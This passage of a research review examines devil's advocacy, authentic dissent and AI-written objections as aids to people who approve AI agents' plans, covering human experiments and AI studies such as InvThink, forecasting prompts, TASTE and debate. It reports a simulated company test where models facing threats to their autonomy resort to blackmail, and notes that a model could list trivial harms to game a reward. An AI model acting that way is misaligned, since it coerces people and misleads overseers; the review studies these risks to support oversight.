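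Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Both techniques again led to better decisions than consensus, but this time they did equally well. The managers who used them also reported rethinking their assumptions more, but were again less willing to accept the outcome. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time under all three methods. This is some evidence that a repeated exercise need not turn into a ritual, although managers in a study have more reason to keep making an effort than people who do the exercise every day at work.

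Low acceptance of a decision is a serious problem when the people who made it also have to carry it out. It should matter less with an AI agent, which will carry out an approved plan even if the approver was reluctant.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation for these results in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups using either technique produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did individually, on average, which suggests that organised conflict helps a group use its members' abilities. An approver working alone has no colleagues to draw on.

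Another line of experiments comes closer to plan approval. In the "expert approach", staff experts analyse a problem and recommend a strategy, and the decision is based on their proposal. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. In some of this research, participants never met a critic. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, they received an expert's report, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, either in writing or on videotape, and then recommended a strategy for a company. Someone reading a statement of objections to an AI plan is in much the same position.

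Devil's advocacy does not suit every group. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no single right answer. They formed each group from people who were all high or all low in cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinct considerations a person weighs and connects. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In the low-complexity groups, it led to worse recommendations and less equal participation than in the other groups. People who struggle to build a better plan may gain little from being told what is wrong with the current one. Because all 25 groups used one technique or the other, the experiment cannot show whether either was better than ordinary discussion.

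Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, compared teams that had a devil's advocate with teams that talked freely. In a hidden profile problem, each member has a clue that the others lack, and the team can find the best solution only by combining the clues. The teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to put together.

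*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews the 52 studies published since Mason's and concludes that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry. The results also depend on whether people take an active part in the conflict or only receive what it produces. Most of the experimental subjects were students, and the experiments left out leadership, which clearly played a role in the organisations. The students also had nothing to lose if their group ignored the devil's advocate, while an employee who keeps attacking the boss's plan may well suffer for it.

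### The same words from a sincere critic

These experiments mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth wanted to know whether an assigned critic was as good as a sincere one. In two studies published in 2001, she and her colleagues kept the critic's arguments the same and changed only why the critic seemed to be making them.

In the first study, the researchers sat people in groups of four around a table divided by partitions and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each person had to choose how much to award for pain and suffering, from eight bands that began at "$1 to $75,000" and ended above $525,000. The researchers had tested the case and knew that people would choose a low figure, and everyone chose one below $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the other three members had all been written in advance. Two of these supposed members agreed with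 the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued for high compensation out of apparent conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of what people had read, and noted which side each supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth calls this "bolstering", and a devil's advocate is meant to do the opposite. An approver who reads an objection and immediately thinks of three reasons why the plan is still fine may be doing the same thing.

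Nemeth concludes that people facing a devil's advocate convince themselves they were right all along. However, she describes comparing them with people who faced sincere dissent. Her account doesn't compare them with people who heard no dissent, which would be needed to show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic at all. It also doesn't give the size of any difference.

The first study left the devil's advocate's own opinion unknown, so participants might have discounted her because they assumed she didn't mean it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate:

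| Dissenter | Had the experimenter asked her to argue this side? | What the group knew of her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | No | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate, view unknown | Yes | Nothing |
| Devil's advocate, opposed | Yes | She believed the reverse |
| Devil's advocate, in agreement | Yes | She believed what she argued |

The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, while an accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and assessed their quality. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, and which of the three a group had faced made no difference.

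The last row of the table is surprising. Everybody knew that this woman believed what she was saying, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter, yet the experimenter's request was enough to remove the benefit. This counts against one of Nemeth's explanations, that people cannot tell whether a role-player believes what she says, because here they could. Her other suggestions fit better. Someone who objects on request shows no courage, and people may engage less with a role-player because they cannot win her over. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

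The gap may be even wider outside the laboratory. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that assigned arguments sway listeners less because people make them with less confidence. Lower confidence cannot explain Nemeth's results, since her devil's advocates and genuine dissenters used identical scripts, but it would widen the gap in a meeting where the devil's advocate has to improvise.

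### What groups choose to read

A group that has settled on a plan tends to look for information that supports it. In three earlier experiments, one with managers, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that this bias grew stronger as more members started with the same preference. A team that already likes the storage plan, for example, might ask the new provider for testimonials and never open the firm's contracts.

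Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether real disagreement and devil's advocacy could prevent a one-sided search for evidence. They asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred, then put them into groups of three that either agreed or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent the one-sided search. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because people who feel sure of a choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

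This experiment complements Nemeth's because the participants were working adults, the dissenters were real group members rather than scripted accomplices, and the researchers measured which information people looked for. Approvers also have to look for the right information.

Real disagreement can also lead to better decisions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members began with different preferences chose the best one more often, even when every member was initially wrong.

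Genuine dissent and devil's advocacy may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Perhaps the assigned role made it more acceptable for people who already had doubts to voice them. If so, appointing a devil's advocate will do less for a group in which nobody has doubts.

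### How both sets of results can hold

An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one, so most of the evidence is consistent. Whether devil's advocacy looks like a success or a failure depends largely on which of these a study compares it with.

That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Nemeth and colleagues found no benefit from any version of devil's advocacy, not just a smaller one. The results probably differ partly because Nemeth's team counted the ideas that individuals came up with after the discussion, whereas the management researchers mostly judged the decision or the assumptions behind it. A critic who points out that a sales forecast is wrong can improve a strategy without making anyone more creative.

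The studies also differed in how much freedom the critic had. Nemeth's accomplice had to stick to her script, which isolated the effect of sincerity but prevented her from finding anything new. A devil's advocate in an open discussion can go back to the case and notice an error that everyone else has missed, so the management experiments measure the value of the criticism together with the effect of the role.

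The German experiments suggest an easy way for an organisation to find genuine dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people for their preferences before any discussion. A firm could likewise ask a few colleagues how they would cut the storage bill before it shows them the agent's plan. Anyone whose answer differs from the plan could serve as the critic without being assigned an opinion.

### Israel's official dissenters

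Intelligence agencies have used devil's advocacy for decades because their analysts can easily become attached to a shared theory about an enemy. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a US Army handbook that recommends the technique when analysts seem to agree on a critical issue.

Israel made devil's advocacy the permanent job of one unit. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt did not want a war, and the attack on Yom Kippur surprised the country. The following year, military intelligence set up a department nicknamed "Ipcha Mistabra", an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the department sees the same intelligence as the main research branch and argues against its conclusions.

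By September 2023, the prevailing view was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. In notes sent to decision-makers across the army and the government on September 21 and 26, and at two intelligence meetings, he argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. Hamas attacked on October 7. These details come from a letter he wrote that December, reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an interest in showing that he had been right, but he gave dates and said that the notes had circulated widely, so others could check his account.

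Al Majalla argues that senior officials had stopped listening to the unit long before. The unit's job was to contradict a good intelligence service, so it was bound to be wrong most of the time. If the research branch is right in 19 assessments out of 20, a unit that disputes all of them will be wrong in 19 out of 20, however well it does its work. In signal detection terms, its discrimination is zero, because it objects to sound and flawed assessments alike. A general can learn nothing from the fact that the unit objected, only from its reasons, which he may be too busy to read.

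The charge is plausible, but October 7 doesn't establish it, because Israeli commanders ignored genuine dissenters too. Hanauer and Connell describe border sentries and junior analysts reporting that Hamas was rehearsing a large attack. A signals intelligence sergeant warned that Hamas had practised a plan that Israel had already obtained, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". One commander threatened to court-martial a sentry if she kept talking about "nonsense". These dissenters believed their warnings and had evidence from the border, but they lacked rank.

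The unit's head seems to have believed his own warning. That puts him in the last row of Nemeth's table, as a devil's advocate who agrees with the case he was appointed to make. His superiors may have discounted him because of his job, or because they discounted everyone who contradicted the theory. Hanauer and Connell favour the second, broader explanation and blame a rigid hierarchy and leaders who would not question their assumptions. They also describe the devil's advocate function as "greatly diminished", so an organisation can evidently keep an office for dissent long after the office's work has stopped influencing it.

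### An agent's objections to its own plan

When a firm requires an agent to list the strongest objections to its plan, it is assigning dissent. The agent will list some whether the plan is good or bad, and the approver knows it. The agent has also just recommended the plan, so it resembles the devil's advocate who was known to disagree with what she argued. If Nemeth's results carry over, the approver will think less about the case against the plan than they would after hearing the same objections from a worried colleague, and may find more reasons to say yes. After a few hundred such lists, the approver may treat them as Israeli officials reportedly treated the unit's assessments.

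At least one set of instructions for AI systems already reflects this concern. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent* tells a model not to present its own contrarian view as authentic dissent and to recommend finding a real dissenter when the stakes are high.

Nemeth allows that a written exercise can come close to genuine dissent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, she describes people who spend several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong and then answer questions about it, which she likens to "a clone of authentic dissent". But the benefit she has in mind goes to the writer, and here the writer is the agent.

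The best reply to all this is that an approver can check a written objection without knowing what its author believes. With the storage plan, they can look up the new provider's recovery times and ask colleagues how often they need old files in a hurry, and the answers don't depend on the agent's sincerity. Similarly, when the Promoter of the Faith, the original devil's advocate, showed that a miracle was a fraud, he damaged the case for sainthood even if he privately revered the candidate.

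This reply is strong when an objection makes a specific claim about the world. It is weaker for an objection such as "staff may find the change disruptive", which fits almost any plan and which nobody can look up. The reply also assumes that the approver will make the effort to check. The Israeli warnings pointed to things that commanders could have investigated, including a written attack plan, but the commanders did not think it worthwhile. Researchers have begun to test directly how people respond when an AI system plays the devil's advocate.

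Checking also covers only the objections that have been written down. Nemeth's central claim is that sincere dissent prompts people to search for information themselves, even when the dissenter is wrong. Suppose the head of IT opposes the storage plan because she mistakenly thinks the new provider is about to go bankrupt. The approver might look into the company to settle the argument and notice that its data centres are all abroad. A correct and easily verified warning about recovery times would not have led the approver to that discovery.

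## Whether a model can find the flaws in its own plan

An agent can list only the objections it has found, so researchers have tried the same techniques on AI models, before a person sees the plan. If a premortem made a model better at finding flaws, the agent might drop the storage plan on its own, or at least report the best reason against it.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

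In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, including summaries the models had written themselves. They measured how well a model could distinguish flawed answers from sound ones and compared this with how well it could describe the flaws. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not express in a critique.

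Those models are long out of date, but the finding raised a hope that much later work relies on, which is that the right request might bring out knowledge a model already has. This can't work for facts the model does not have.

In an early test, telling a model to ignore a hint or to reflect on its answer was not enough to remove the hint's effect. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62 questions with numerical answers. For example, when asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, the models saw the temperature from a week earlier and then a hint, which was someone's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the models gave higher answers with the higher hint. Lou and Sun concluded that a model needs hints from several angles, which means more information and not just more thought about the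 same information.

### Listing harms before answering

More encouraging results come from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*. They describe their method as premortem reasoning, although it asks what harm an answer could do, not why it has already failed. The model works in three steps:

1. It lists harms that could result from its answer.
2. It analyses the consequences of each harm.
3. It turns the analysis into constraints and writes an answer that respects them.

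With the storage plan, a model might list the loss of a file, work out that this could leave the firm unable to settle a dispute with a customer, and then propose keeping the old copies for six months.

An ordinary model draws its answer y from a probability distribution p(y | x), where x is the request. InvThink first draws z = (H, A, M) from p(z | x), where H is the list of harms, A the analysis and M the constraints, and then draws the answer from p(y | x, z). The harms come before the answer, so they can change it, whereas an agent could write objections after it has settled on a plan.

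The simplest version only adds these instructions to the prompt. Kim and colleagues also trained models to follow the steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, wrote example analyses for about 30,000 conversations, with an average of 2.4 harms each, and smaller models learned to reproduce the analyses and the answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote four responses to each request, a moderation tool scored the safety of each final answer, and training favoured the responses whose answers scored higher.

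The main tests were TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, and a simulated company in which a model that faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict of goals may do something harmful, such as blackmail. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, scored as follows:

| Method | Harmfulness on TRIDENT (1 to 5) | Harmful actions in the simulated company |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3.12 | 7% |
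| Instruction to be safe | 2.39 | 6% |
| InvThink instructions | 2.02 | 2% |
| Ordinary safety training | 1.62 | 2% |
| InvThink training | 1.22 | 0% |

Asking for specific harms did more than an instruction to be safe, much as considering the opposite did more for Lord and colleagues' participants than an instruction to be fair. The effect of the training is harder to interpret. Ordinary safety training accounts for a fall from 3.12 to 1.62, so InvThink is responsible for at most the last 0.40 points. Some of that may come from Gemini's knowledge, because the ordinary training did not include the analyses Gemini wrote. Gemini was also one of the three AI judges that rated harmfulness. Kim and colleagues recommend that future work use judges that played no part in the training, and say that Gemini's contribution as the teacher still needs to be separated from the method's.

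Every request on TRIDENT is harmful, so a model that refused everything would do very well. A low harmfulness score could therefore reflect a change of criterion as well as better discrimination. Kim and colleagues also tried a reward that penalises refusals of safe requests. The request behind an agent's plan is usually innocent, like the one to cut a storage bill, and the danger is in how the agent carries it out. The simulated company is closer to that situation, but it tests whether the model behaves badly, not whether it notices an honest mistake.

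These benchmarks measure whether the model's answers are safer, but not whether it listed the most important harms. The reward in the second stage of training also depends only on the final answer. A model could therefore list trivial harms, give a safe answer and receive full marks. This matters a great deal to an approver who relies on the list, though it may not matter to someone who sees only the answer. A better test would plant a serious flaw in a task and record whether the model lists it, and how near the top.

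Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models know of harms that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. If so, listing harms should help more as models grow. It did in Google's Gemma 3 family, where safety scores rose almost twice as steeply with model size under InvThink's instructions to list harms as under a plain instruction to be safe. In two families of Qwen models, InvThink also scored higher than the plain instruction, but its scores rose slightly less steeply with size, so the gap did not widen as the explanation predicts.

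### Premortem prompts and forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test because events eventually show whether the model was right. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that would resolve in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations. In the premortem version, they told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, then that it had definitely not happened, and to explain each outcome.

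The researchers graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so they had plenty of room to improve.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
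|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 points |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

In the main analysis, none of the first four changes had an effect distinguishable from chance. The premortem seemed to help in a simpler analysis, but not after Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts tested. Three prompts still showed gains after that correction, two of which asked how often similar events happen, but those gains disappeared in the main analysis. Combining prompts did not reliably help either, including in tests with o1 and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before they answer.

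The prompt that told models to propose, evaluate and select made forecasts clearly worse. Having an agent compare alternative plans is a similar routine, so this result gives some reason to doubt that it will improve the agent's choice. Self-critique also moved forecasts further from 50% without making them reliably more accurate. A premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan, but these models tended to give more confident forecasts after almost any prompt to reason, including those that asked them to doubt their answer.

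All of these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature one week later, also left little to discover. Each forecast was a single number, so the study could not show whether the premortem produced good reasons that the number did not reflect.

### Asking for several answers

Newer models do not always respond well to this kind of request either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six set-ups, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on tasks covering biases such as anchoring and hindsight bias. The models gave either one estimate or five, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right.

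Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy, particularly if time passes between them. No time passes when a model writes five estimates in a single response. In one of Jhang's examples, the model read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked once. When asked for five estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5% with a weighted average of 1.925%, so the extra estimates barely changed the result.

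Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking the models for weights raised three measures of error by between 2 and 4 percentage points. Using the weights to calculate the average, instead of counting every estimate equally, changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points, so the error rose because the request led the models to produce worse estimates.

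Requiring the agent to write a statement of objections might likewise change its judgment, for better or worse, as well as record it. The alternatives it lists could also resemble Jhang's five estimates. An agent that has decided to move the records might list three other providers and never consider leaving them where they are.

### Choosing between research proposals

An agent that finds objections to its plan also has to decide which are serious. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a related skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

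The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. The range is probably wider than that, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. Fable 5 also needed its highest reasoning setting to reach 60%, and scored only 48% at a low one.

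Two of the models' weaknesses would matter in plan approval. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. An agent with the same bias would rate the storage plan highly because it delivers exactly the 30% saving the firm requested.

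The test measures a model's agreement with researchers who often disagree among themselves. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, and in 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the copy of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum objected that the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Some low scores may therefore reflect the researchers' haste or differences in taste rather than errors by the models.

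An agent drawing up a plan for a firm can usually look things up instead of judging the plan from its text alone, and doing so would have been enough to find the contract.

How well a plan is presented is a poor guide to whether the agent has found the flaws in it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that when experts compared AI research proposals with human papers without knowing which was which, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

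### Objections the agent never found

A model may omit the strongest objection because it did not find it. The agent in the storage example may never have opened the contract. It may have read the clause weeks earlier, during another task, and not connected it with the use of a provider abroad. Or it may have noticed the problem and judged slow recovery more serious. The approver reads the same statement in each case, and training the agent to be more honest would not change that statement.

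Statements of objections are also likely to be weakest where approvers most need them. An agent that finds a serious flaw will normally fix it or choose another plan. Suppose that 100 draft plans each contain a serious flaw, and that the agent finds and corrects 80 of them. The other 20 plans reach the approver with statements that don't mention the flaw. A better model might find 95 and leave only five flawed plans, but the statements attached to those five would still omit the flaw. The objections that do appear mostly concern flaws the agent found and decided to accept.

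This is a simplified case, since an agent can notice a flaw, underrate it and still list it. An approver who reads the objection may then see that the flaw is fatal. A statement of objections is most useful in this situation, because the approver can apply their own judgment to a flaw the agent has already found.

A narrower question may work better than a request for more objections at finding flaws the agent missed. An agent asked for the strongest objections to its plan has to decide where to look. If the person approving the plan instead asks, "Does any customer contract restrict where we keep these records?", the agent will look in the contracts and may well find, within seconds, a clause it left out of its statement.

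## Counter-evidence and objections supplied by AI to human deciders

When an AI finds a serious flaw in a plan, the person deciding still has to understand it, and researchers have tried several ways of presenting contrary arguments. An AI can lay out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, or act as devil's advocate and challenge whatever a person or group prefers. Two AIs can also argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In a statement of objections, by contrast, the AI that chose the plan also criticises it. Experiments with the other three methods are still the best available evidence on how people respond to counter-arguments from an AI.

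### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends a decision. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

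Miller argues that most decision-support tools make a recommendation and give explanations that support it and count against everything else. Someone who doubts the recommendation learns little about whether another option might be better. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people narrow down their options and shows them the evidence on each, usually without recommending one. The idea draws on research by Gary Klein, who invented the premortem, and his colleagues. They found that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options, then examine them one at a time, and that good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

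Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Moving seven years of customer records is such a decision, unlike approving a single command. But a finished plan is already a recommendation, so an agent would have to present the evidence before writing one. In the storage example, it could set out the case for and against each option (moving the records, compressing them or leaving them alone) and write a timetable only after the approver had chosen.

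Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this house is expensive", and x is a fact about the house. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For example, if good locations are four times as common among expensive houses as among others, a good location has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, and raises the log odds that the house is expensive by that amount.

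In the first experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence on all three prices, also without a prediction.

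| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence on all three prices reduced overreliance by about 20 percentage points and raised underreliance by about seven. If disagreeing with the model counts as a refusal, these averages give a d′ of about 0.3 for the first group, 0.1 for the second and 0.6 for the third. Hiding the prediction made people disagree with the model more often, but it didn't help them judge when to disagree. Showing the evidence on every option did improve that judgment, although it remained poor. The third group also gave more accurate probabilities and took no longer.

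In the second experiment, 95 people explained their answers to the same questions. Those who saw the evidence on every price relied on it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price although the correct answer was high, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". The same could happen with the storage plan if the agent had never read the contract.

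### Whether people use the evidence

The benefit did not appear in the next test. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age and education, and could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. One group had no help from AI. Others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. The evaluative AI group had to click a separate button to see each side of the evidence.

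The evaluative AI group did worst, with an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences could have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

In the evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 people opened both kinds of evidence every time. Skipped evidence can't fully explain why the group did not do reliably better than people without help, because people who saw all the evidence automatically didn't either. The AI model was also only slightly more accurate than unaided people, so its evidence had little to add.

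Another problem is that people given both sides of a question may not weigh them. In explaining how they had decided, 92% of people without help mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people who had help from the AI may have left some of the thinking to it.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. For each verdict, people chose whether to use it or do more research, which is close to approving or refusing it. They could open two documents the AI had relied on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither.

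Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to either figure. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Warren and colleagues think it helped that the documents opened in the same window as the verdict.

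All the groups could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved decisions. But it suggests that people use written explanations in place of some of their own checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. A statement of objections might likewise make an approver less likely to open the firm's contracts.

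The wording of the question may also matter. In three pilot sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers wanted them to evaluate the AI, so they instead asked whether to use its verdict and added a time limit. Three sessions are weak evidence, but on an approval screen, approvers are also usually asked whether to accept the AI's proposal. Asking "Is it safe to move these records?" might lead more of them to read the documents.

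### AI devil's advocates

An AI devil's advocate looks only for what is wrong with the person's choice. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this role with two others. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They gave an answer, saw the AI's input, then gave a final answer.

As a recommender, the AI gave its own answer and highlighted the words that had influenced it. As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the person's answer and suggested another category to consider, even when its own answer matched the person's. The AI was about 90% accurate for some participants and about 65% accurate for others. People working alone were about 80% accurate.

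The devil's advocate tended to reduce overreliance but raise underreliance. With the less accurate AI, people accepted fewer of its mistakes than when it made recommendations. With the more accurate one, they more often gave a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. People therefore did best when the more accurate AI made recommendations and when the less accurate one acted as an analyser, although the analyser reliably beat only the devil's advocate.

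Each group in these results had little more than 20 people, and the more accurate AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items, so its overreliance figures depend on those two. The pattern still makes sense, because a devil's advocate that objects to every answer will often object to correct ones. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was, so people who approve AI plans may tire of routine objections too.

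In this experiment, the AI criticised an answer that the person had just given, and many people defend their own answers. An approver did not write the agent's plan, so they may find criticism of it easier to accept. But they will not have worked through the problem first, so they may be worse at telling a serious objection from a trivial one.

Other researchers have put AI devil's advocates into groups. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged the conclusions of teams that were predicting risks. The teams examined the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, made better decisions. The 2026 paper extends the approach to novice designers, whose work has no single correct answer. It notes that people assigned as devil's advocates can argue superficially because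 they don't believe what they are saying. An AI may avoid that problem, but its listeners still know that it is objecting on request. In Nemeth's experiments with people, that knowledge was enough to remove the benefit of dissent.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI could help a junior member who disagreed with everyone else. In each of 12 groups, three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed by text whom to promote and which company to hire. Seniors expected to decide whether the junior would receive a quarter of the full payment, although everyone was eventually paid the same. The researchers gave seniors reasons to prefer a stable choice and juniors reasons to prefer an ambitious one. In one of the two discussions, an AI posted a counter-argument about every eight messages.

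With the AI, juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale for the discussion and from 4.1 to 5.0 for the decision. Seniors were also more satisfied. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." However, the AI did not reliably change how safe people felt speaking up, and juniors still felt much less safe than seniors. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

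Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the groups made better decisions, and people can be satisfied with a bad decision. Their result is most relevant to organisations where several people review a plan. An employee who has doubts about the storage plan but doesn't want to contradict the finance director could point to an objection already on the screen.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and criticise each other's case, and a judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it against a capable opponent.

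Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. An ordinary proposal resembles consultancy because the approver hears from only one AI, which is arguing for its plan. But consultancy is a harsher test, because an agent normally proposes a plan that it has judged to be good.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe early results on debate as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the first experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In later ones, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters, whether AIs or people, could read a text that the judge could not see. When debaters lacked that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. People approving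 AI plans are closer to the situation in which debate helped, since an agent has usually read files that they have not.

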